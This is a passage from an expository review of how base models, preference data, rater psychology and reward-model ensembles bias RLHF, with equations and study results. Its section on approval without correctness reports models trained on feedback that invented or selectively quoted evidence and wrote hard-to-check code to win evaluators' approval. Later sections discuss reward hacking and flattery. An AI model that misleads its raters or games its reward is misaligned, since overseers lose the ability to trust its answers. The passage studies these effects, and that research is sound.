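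The range from 0.73 to 0.93 warrants some caution because the conversion to percentages depends on the scale of the scores. If one reward model scores an option 3 points higher than another, the conversion gives a split of 95 to 5. If a second model scores the same option only 0.3 points higher, the split is 57 to 43. On a question where people divide 60 to 40, the second model looks much closer to human opinion, although both models rank the options in the same order.

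Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. This had little effect and often made the match slightly worse, so a developer can't rely on instructions to correct a reward model's leanings.

Some of the differences seem to come from the base model. On a test of social stereotypes, OpenAssistant's reward model based on DeBERTa tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while its two reward models based on Pythia tended to choose the answer that there was not enough information. But the study did not hold the preference data fixed across models, so the differences could also come from the data. The shared ranking of groups could likewise come from similar pretraining text or from similar preference data.

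### The base model's influence on finished language models

In concurrent work, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, 2025) found that the base model has a lasting influence on language models after preference training. They borrowed a task from politeness research. Someone bakes a cake and asks what the speaker thinks of it, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model then chooses the speaker's reply from eight options, four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both kind and informative about a terrible cake tend to say something indirect, such as that it was "not amazing".

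The researchers fitted a formula from psychology to the models' choices. It treats the value of a reply as a weighted sum of three things:

- how much the reply reveals about the speaker's real opinion,
- how good it makes the listener feel,
- how well it shows the listener the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

The weights describe a model's priorities. Murthy and colleagues tracked them while training a Qwen and a Llama model, each on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO.

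The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Afterwards, Qwen still gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to the impression the speaker makes, with every dataset and method. In both models, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data raised the weight on the listener's feelings. Neither dataset made the two models' weights converge.

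This agrees with the reward model experiments, but here the base model influenced the result directly, not through a reward model. Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is itself based on Llama, in all the PPO runs. The remaining difference between Qwen and Llama must therefore have come from their own starting weights or from the KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model. The study is good evidence that the base model affects the final result, but it adds little to the case that reward models inherit values.

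One measurement suggests that a shared reward model can reduce differences between models. The formula also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the speaker wants to appear honest rather than kind. PPO brought this estimate to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset, whereas DPO left Qwen near 1 and Llama lower. The developers had already instruction-tuned both models, so their starting points did not come from pretraining alone.

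### Errors that come from the preference data

Reward models can also be wrong for reasons mostly unrelated to their base model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

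The researchers tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork data. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. On average, people slightly disliked the added features. The correlation between a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

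The training data was part of the cause. Among 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, the answer with the list won 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. Jargon may do well in ordinary data because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it, even if people dislike it when nothing else changes. A reward model that learns to favor the jargon itself will then misjudge the rewritten pairs.

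These errors count against attributing most of a reward model's faults to its base model. If every base model picks up the same shortcut from the same data, swapping one for another will not remove it. But the base model may still affect how strong the shortcut becomes. In the specificity example, the data could not separate two features, and the representation determined how much credit each received. The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study shared a dataset, so the study could have tested for such an effect, but it reported averages over all four.

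To correct this, they added comparisons that separate the features. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent overall, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose somewhat for agreement with the user, and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists, where the reward models had already been close to people's preferences and the new examples overcorrected them.

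Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. A developer looking only at that benchmark would have missed both the original errors and the improvement.

### How training on one value affects others

The specificity example assumes that a model's representation predicts how training generalises. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in October 2026, using language models instead of reward models. They trained four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen3, to follow one value at a time, and measured how much each model's behaviour changed across 66 values. In each test, the model chose between two actions that were supported by different values.

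They then tried to predict these changes before training. For each value, they had the base model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They predicted that training on one value would also strengthen others with similar differences. These predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions. Training on one value may therefore have little effect on another, even if a policy document describes them in similar terms.

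A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it supports the idea that the effects of preference training spread along associations that already exist in the base model. Training a model on comparisons about one value also changes other values that no rater was asked about.

In the same study, the pattern of which values resembled which was similar across models. The correlation averaged 0.84 overall and ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 between individual Olmo and Qwen models. This makes the choice of base model look less important. If base models organise values in nearly the same way, training on the same comparisons should affect other values similarly whichever model a developer uses.

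This is compatible with the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love". Two models can agree that friendship is closer to love than to success and still differ in how highly they score all three. Training could then push both in the same direction without removing the difference between them, which is roughly what happened to the Qwen and Llama models on the politeness task. Models that organise concepts similarly may also share errors, which comparing them with each other would not reveal.

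### Pretraining text as evidence of human values

The features a reward model inherits from its base model may help it learn human values as well as bias it. People wrote most of the text that base models learn from, including advice columns, novels, court rulings and arguments about right and wrong. A preference dataset records the choices of far fewer people, often made quickly and about a narrow range of answers. On this view, a reward model without the inherited features would contain less information about human values and could not learn from so few comparisons.

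*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) provides the best evidence for this argument. It tests whether four pretrained models with no instruction tuning or RLHF can label moral claims as true or false without any human labels to learn from. One such claim is that it is polite to quit a job with no notice.

Internal coherence maximization starts with random labels for a few claims. It then proposes labels for more claims and revisions to earlier labels, and usually keeps a change if it improves an overall score. The score is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The method also corrects labels that contradict each other. The result is the set of judgements that fit together best according to the model.

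All four models reached at least 81 percent agreement with people on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. They did better than the corresponding chat models and about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. When the researchers just asked the pretrained models for answers, agreement was much lower, and the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than chance. So a model can contain usable information about moral judgements that its default answers don't show. A reward model is well placed to use that information because it discards the output layer and keeps the representation.

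The method also reduced some social biases. One test measured whether models affirmed human rights equally for 213 identities, such as nationalities and religions. Pretrained models failed in about 12 percent of cases, chat models in about 10 percent, and models using the new method in 4.1 percent. Most of the improvement on this test came from making better use of what the models had already learned in pretraining, and the developers' own post-training had contributed little.

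These results are strongest where people agree. On ETHICS, a second benchmark, the smaller Llama model reached 86 percent on everyday moral judgements but only 60 percent on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases, and its annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Agreement with their labels is evidence that pretraining captures common judgements in those countries, but not evidence about contested questions, such as how to weigh freedom against love. Both benchmarks were public before developers trained these models, so the pretraining text may have included some of the labelled examples.

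Llama and Gemma both learned from huge amounts of human writing but ended up with different priorities. Human values in general can't explain that difference, so it must come from the data each developer collected, filtered or generated, and from how it trained the model. Even if both models contain evidence about people, a defender of the prior would need a further reason to trust the balance of priorities in either one.

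Even if the base model's tendencies are good evidence about human values, they can receive too much weight because they enter twice, first through the reward model and then through the KL penalty. Preference matching, the remedy Xiao and colleagues propose, would remove only one of these influences. The tendencies a reward model inherits help it recognise that cruelty is wrong, but they also affect how it ranks "Freedom" and "Love". The comparisons alone may not contain enough information to correct that ranking while preserving the judgement about cruelty.

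## How the model's text affects the raters' judgement

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still miss what they value, if the model's writing influenced those choices. Suppose two raters compare a text recommending coffee with one recommending tea. One has drunk tea every morning for thirty years and picks tea however well the coffee text reads. The other starts with no preference and forms one on the spot, picking whichever text is more pleasant to read. If a different model rewrote both texts without changing the recommendations, the tea drinker would still pick tea, but the other rater might switch.

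The model's text can also change a rater's choice without changing the rater's preference. A rater who wants a correct answer but cannot check the facts has to rely on signs such as a confident tone. The text then affects only what the rater believes about the answer, so better-informed choices might still reveal the rater's values.

### Familiar text

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to find easily read statements more truthful. Drawing on such findings, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text over unusual text of equal quality. They call this typicality bias, and they model the reward behind raters' choices as

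r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's value apart from its familiarity, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. A base model's probability for the answer, π_ref, measures how typical the text is. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally valuable answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation had about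 a 59 percent chance of being rated more helpful, compared with 50 percent if the raters were unbiased. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Typicality bias therefore raises the exponent on the reference model's probabilities above 1. In the four-answer example, suppose A, B and C are equally valuable. Unbiased raters would score them equally, and training would leave their probabilities at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005.

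The bias can even make training harmful. With the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, and α and β both at 1, the trained model gives A 72 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C 3 percent. Its average score is 0.30, down from 0.35 before training. Unbiased raters would have raised it to 0.81.

These examples use an α chosen for easy arithmetic, and the HelpSteer estimates can't directly replace it. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the exponent applies to the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the average corresponds to only about 0.003 on the total. The odds are a better guide to the size of the effect. When typicality was measured with Llama, a lead of one standard deviation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42. If the reward model learns this tendency exactly, training at β = 1 also multiplies the answer's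 probability relative to its rival's by 1.42, and training at β = 0.1 multiplies it by about 33.

The estimates may include some preference for quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may well give a low probability to clumsy text, which raters have good reason to find less helpful. Separating this preference from the effect of predictability would require pairs that differ only in predictability, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found such pairs hard to make. Asking a model for improbable stories did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature and searching through ordinary stories for unpredictable ones both worked, but when the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they gave three of the less predictable stories 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence,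 compared with one of the more predictable ones.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four more preference datasets with five base models. The base models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability about 54 to 62 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers could not match these pairs for correctness, and because GPT-4 labelled one dataset and models may have labelled part of another.

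Later work limits the claim in two ways. First, it casts doubt on the assumption that reward keeps rising with log-probability. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reanalysed ratings in which people scored human writing highest and text from beam search, a method that looks for high-probability sequences, lowest. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes a text generator that had the second-best predictability score among those compared, but that a model judge ranked last. Raters may favour the more typical of two ordinary chatbot replies, but they don't want the most probable text possible.

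The other limit is that raters may account for only part of a model's narrowness. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the predictability of stories written by two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Measured with an unrelated base model, the trained models' stories were less surprising per token than those of their own base models, by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. Almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training did add to the change on another measure, which compared how familiar the stories were to each family's trained and base models. Typicality bias may contribute to that second shift, but it can't explain the earlier change from supervised fine-tuning.

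*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* accepts that collecting more preferences would not remove typicality bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it. But in its experiments, the finished models had not uniformly lost variety. Three of the four instruction-tuned models tested gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, each model's solutions were 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to each other as human solutions were, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

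*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a way to get more varied answers without retraining the model. The user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The gain may not come from the probabilities, since a plain request for all possible answers did about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the answers with the plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4 and 93.8 percent, respectively. These results also don't show why the default answers are so alike, because asking for a list could help whatever the cause.

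Typicality bias originates in people, and Llama and GLM can predict which texts people will find familiar because they learned from human writing. If two base models make similar predictions about what is typical, swapping one for the other won't change this part of the result much. But the bias makes raters' scores rise with the reference model's probabilities, so both the KL penalty and the raters favour common answers. A developer who treats raters as an independent check on the model's biases will overestimate how much the raters correct them.

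### What raters believe about the model

A rater may also judge an answer or action by how well they expect the model to carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes has reason to prefer the inland road, even after watching a video of the car driving safely along the cliff.

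They tested this idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers balanced the groups at 46 people each. They analysed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the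 less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The experiment suggests that what people have seen a system do can change how they compare its later behaviour, even when that behaviour is the same for everyone. Filtering by confidence and attention left a small sample, and the participants judged a car, not text. A rater who has just read several invented citations might similarly prefer a hedged answer to a direct one, but the experiment did not test this.

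Dandekar and colleagues also bound the damage that a wrong belief can do. Let δ be the largest error in how valuable the rater thinks an action is, compared with an ideal belief about what the agent will do afterwards. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on each later step relative to the one before it. If J is the expected total reward after training, then

J(trained on the rater's belief) ≥ J(trained on the ideal belief) − δ/(1 − γ)

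An error of one unit can reduce total reward by at most 10 units at γ = 0.9, and by at most 100 at γ = 0.99. The ideal belief is the one that leads raters to give the preferences that produce the best agent after training, which may differ from the belief that the agent will act perfectly. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without noise, that training satisfies every preference, and that the agent learns each situation separately. Since language models generalise from one situation to another, the bound does not directly apply to them.

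A simulation dropped some of these assumptions. An agent moved through a grid with a cliff and made random moves at a fixed rate. When it made no random moves, training on preferences from a rater who knew this earned an average reward of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a rater who assumed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, training with the rater who knew the true rate again earned the most, at −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed a perfect agent. But when 10 percent of the moves were random, training with the rater who assumed a perfect agent earned 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the rater who knew the true rate.

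In this theory, beliefs about the agent's ability matter because of what the agent does next, so they should matter more for a system that carries out a long task than for a chatbot that gives one reply. They also complicate the claim that preferences are distorted if they depend on the model. People who want a clumsy agent to arrive safely should prefer the inland road. If a more capable agent replaces it, they should change their answer, because the best way to serve the same values has changed.

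The researchers therefore recommend showing raters representative samples of the current model's behaviour before they compare anything. They warn that a developer could manipulate raters with the same method by showing them only the model's successes.

### Approval without correctness

Persuasion is harder to defend, because raters end up choosing something that fails their own standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares people's judgements of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. Both tasks had known correct answers.

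For the story questions, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about the stories and the other to general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried human check. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the story answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

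| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Guessing on the story questions would give an error rate of 50 percent, so evaluators did worse than chance when judging answers from the model trained on the task-specific reward. The trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence from the stories. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

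These results may reflect the experiment's flaws more than ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs had made the training unrealistic. Their fuller account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the training program cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the language model usually could not work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics reran the original setup, a trained model answered with the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

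The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. This time correctness rose along with the reward. Next, they removed the full stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy fell a lot, but training still did not raise the reward at the expense of correctness, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The critics repeated only one of the three settings and recruited no human evaluators.

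Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This defence narrows the finding to cases where whatever supplies the reward cannot check the facts. In those cases training can raise approval without raising correctness, since real people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiment offers little evidence on how often that happens in practice. Even the critics think that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead. They add that production systems trained on feedback from users have already behaved this way, though they distinguish users from the paid raters who supply most RLHF data.

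Flattery, unlike persuasion, needs no argument. A rater may prefer a reply that agrees with their existing beliefs because they think it is true, or because they find agreement pleasant. The first reason is a mistake about the answer, while the second is a real preference, though one that many people would disown on reflection. In either case, the covariance result means that how far training spreads flattery depends on both the raters and the model's own replies.

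### Model judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge that compares responses, so the labels reflect the judge's tendencies instead of a human rater's, or both if the dataset mixes human and model labels. People still have some influence, because the judge learned from human text and often from human preferences too.

*Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared language models' labels for texts with people's labels. The models agreed more with each other than with the human annotators, and choosing the most accurate model did not reliably reduce the bias in the labels. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, one language model judge's ranking of text generators had a correlation of 0.67 with nine human evaluators' ranking, while another's had almost no correlation with it.

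Model judges could reinforce the narrowing of model writing if training makes a model both write more predictably and reward predictable writing. Each generation of models would then train the next towards a smaller range. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the two changes go together, using the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr models as judges at every stage of training. Each judge compared 200 pairs of short stories by the other family, in both display orders, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each story being better.

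Training barely changed the judges' preference for the more predictable story. After adjustment for length, no trained judge's estimated preference rose by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. The data are compatible with a larger change, up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most. By comparison, the untrained OLMo-2 judge already favoured the more predictable story by roughly 2.6 points on an average pair.

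Training had clearer effects on other habits. When the question was which story was "more creative", longer stories won more often after training in both families, and the judges' choices depended more on display order. On the same question, the two base models chose a real story over the same words in random order 95 and 88 percent of the time. Every trained judge failed this test, and after supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr preferred the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. The word "creative" contributed to these failures, since every judge passed when asked which text was "better".

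These results are evidence against the concern that models increasingly prefer predictable text, at least for small models judging fiction. The study covers two model families and ten prompts. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for the style of later stages would be hard to distinguish from a preference for predictable text. No judge read stories from its own family, so the study doesn't test whether judges favour their own writing. A developer who used these judges to create preference data would face a more immediate problem, because changing one word in the question could make a competent judge prefer nonsense.

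### Preferences formed while rating

People's answers depend on the question too. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whom Dandekar and colleagues cite, argued that people can form a preference as they state it. In their best-known experiments, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, though the two answers should agree if they measure the same preference.

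If RLHF raters have no prior preference and form one while reading the model's answers, a different model's wording would lead them to form a different preference, and neither would distort a view they already held. A developer would then have to defend its way of asking on grounds other than how well it captures existing preferences. It could argue, for example, that preferences people form after reading a range of well-explained answers deserve more weight than those they form from one model's default answers.

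The usual reply is that some preferences don't depend on how the question is asked. The two bets had similar expected values, so the form of the question could affect which one people preferred. If one bet had offered the larger prize at the same odds, people would presumably have both chosen it and priced it higher. Similarly, someone who asks for the dose of a medicine wants the correct dose, whether they are asked to choose between answers, rate them or price them. Preferences about tone, or about topics the rater has never considered, are more likely to depend on how the question is asked.

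*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI responses with the responses they actually favoured. With the prompt, model and screen position held fixed, length had the strongest association with their choices, though the survey had not asked about it. Relevance and coherence also mattered, while words of caution made almost no difference. The model that wrote the response and the response's screen position together explained 19.5 percent of the variation within conversations, and adding all the measured features of the text raised this to 25.6 percent. The 19.5 percent doesn't measure bias, because some models write better responses.

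The same study offers some evidence that people's broad preferences were stable. In later turns of the conversation, where both responses came from one model, the associations between people's choices and the responses' length, relevance and coherence kept their direction. But the weights fitted to the first turn correctly predicted only 54.8 percent of 17,908 later choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they were a poor guide to individual choices.

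A low figure like this does not prove that people made up their preferences as they went along, since simple measures such as length miss most of what makes a response good. The text can also influence raters without constructing their preferences. The evaluators in the story experiment wanted correct answers before and after training, and earned more for finding them, but the arguments changed their beliefs about which answers were correct. The thesis is more convincing for a rater who has no view on coffee or tea, and for choices among many equally good jokes or poems, where familiarity can decide which one a rater prefers.

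Even a preference that looks stable may depend on the model if it has only been tested on that model's writing. A rater who prefers direct answers to hedged ones across several rewordings may be reacting to how clumsily this model hedges, and might prefer the hedged answers if a model hedged well.

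## Whether ensembles of differently biased models help

If one model's tendencies affect the answers, the scores and the final training, a developer could use several models with different tendencies and hope that they cancel out. A group of models whose outputs a developer combines is called an ensemble. RLHF has room for an ensemble in three places:

- Several models can write the answers that raters compare. This addresses the premise that raters judge only what a model wrote, and partly the premise that the text itself affects the verdict.
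- Several reward models can score the answers. This addresses the premise that a reward model fills gaps in the data with tendencies of its base model.
- Several reference models can anchor the final training. This addresses the premise that training keeps the reference model's prior.

Reducing bias in one part of RLHF does not remove it from the others. In the four-answer example, even a perfect ensemble of reward models would leave the worst answer, A, at 40 percent when β = 1, because the reference model would not change.

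### What averaging removes

Suppose n reward models score an answer y. Write the score from model i as

r_i(y) = v(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)

Here v is the answer's value to people, b is an error that all the models make to the same degree, and e_i is the rest of model i's error. Suppose that, across answers, each e_i has mean zero and variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. This correlation can be well above zero, for example because the models learned from much the same text.

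The average score is v(y) + b(y) plus the average of the individual errors, so the shared bias b stays whole however many models there are. The average of the individual errors has a variance made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging ten models reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.1σ². If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.6, ten models only reduce it to 0.64σ², and a thousand only reduce it to about 0.6σ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective number of models, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.6, ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.7.

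The remaining error matters because training selects answers with high scores, and errors can raise scores. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest form of selection, which draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score across the ensemble. If extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the selected answer's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2V log K) on average, where V is the variance of the ensemble's error. With 16 answers and no shared bias, this limit is 2.4σ for one model, 1.9σ for ten models with ρ = 0.6, and 0.7σ for ten models with uncorrelated errors.

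Averaging can fail even when the models look diverse. In the specificity example, reward models from three base models scored D at 2.7, 1.5 and 0.3, while its true score is 3. All three underrated D because they attributed some of the value of specificity to length. The average score is 1.5, which puts D below C.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

Instead of averaging the scores, a developer can take the lowest one in the ensemble, which protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, so answers lose points when the models disagree about them. The table applies these rules to C, D and a piece of nonsense that one of the three reward models overrates.

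| Answer | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 2.7, 1.5, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Nonsense | 6, 1, 0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The mean ranks the nonsense first. The two cautious rules rank it last, but they also lower D, the best answer. The reward models' scores differ for both D and the nonsense because raters have compared neither. Such rules therefore favour answers like those already in the comparison set, which strengthens the influence of the model that wrote them.

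Taking the minimum score across an ensemble also requires the reward models to share a zero point. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others do, and its score would then always be the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

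### Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Two studies from late 2023 established most of what researchers know about ensembles in RLHF. Both looked at overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising during training while the real quality of the answers falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to label the comparisons and measure the final quality. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer.

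When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the answers chosen by ensembles were about 30 percent better on average than those chosen by single reward models. When they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, the gain was about 75 percent. With those wrong labels, quality eventually fell if they averaged the ensemble's scores, but not if they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for variance among the scores. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules prevented a decline with a KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced the quality of the result.

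These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about base-model bias, because all five members could have inherited the same tendency from the one pretrained model. The ensemble reduced the random variation from fine-tuning and wrong labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the model's starting weights and determined which part of a large web corpus it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used real human preferences.

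The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on those two tasks. They differed much more when they chose among new answers. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different best answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

| Reward used to choose summaries | How often the evaluator preferred them to the original model's |
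|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The figures are for the largest reward models and the mean rule. The choice of rule made little difference, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall.

The evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. The researchers therefore also used Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but its judgments showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse.

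Some errors survived in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Three of the five members produced this result when used alone, and so did the ensemble's average. Summaries roughly doubled in length, although the data showed only a slight preference for longer ones. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, because this left fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers suggest that training had moved the outputs so far from those in the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

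The five T5 models had the same architecture and learned from the same corpus, so they were more alike than Llama and Gemma are. The study is good evidence that differences from pretraining reduce error more than differences from fine-tuning do, but it does not show how much more error an ensemble of different model families would remove.

More recent work often tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects to the compute needed to run several large models during training. It trains one reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and uses the width of that range to stabilise reinforcement learning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also replaces the single score with a probability distribution. It derives one adjusted reward from that distribution for the usual KL-penalised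 objective, so developers don't have to choose among rules such as taking the mean or the minimum. Both approaches address uncertainty about the score, but a range from one reward model cannot show whether a different base model would have put the whole range somewhere else.

### What disagreement between reward models can reveal

An ensemble of different model families can show when reward scores depend on the base model. Suppose a reward model built on Llama scores "Freedom" two points above "Love", and one built on Gemma, trained on the same comparisons, scores it two points below. The developer learns that the ranking depends on the choice of base model because the comparisons were not enough to determine it, and can then ask raters how the two compare.

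The disagreement does not show which model is right. The average of the two scores is a tie, which is correct only if people are evenly divided. If 80 percent would choose "Freedom", the correct lead is about 1.4 points. The average also depends on which models the developer includes, even when the raters' preferences stay the same. Adding a second Llama model with the same scores would put "Freedom" ahead by 0.7 points. Adding instead a Qwen model that scored "Love" three points above "Freedom" would put "Love" ahead by one point.

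Nor does a lack of disagreement show that the scores are right. Measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. If the models are equally accurate and have no constant differences between them, Afrin and Shihab show that its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n

With ten models and ρ = 0.6, the disagreement is 0.36σ² and the variance of the ensemble's error is 0.64σ². If ρ rises to 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.09σ², but the error variance rises to 0.91σ². A developer who looked only at disagreement would therefore trust the second ensemble more, even though it is less accurate.

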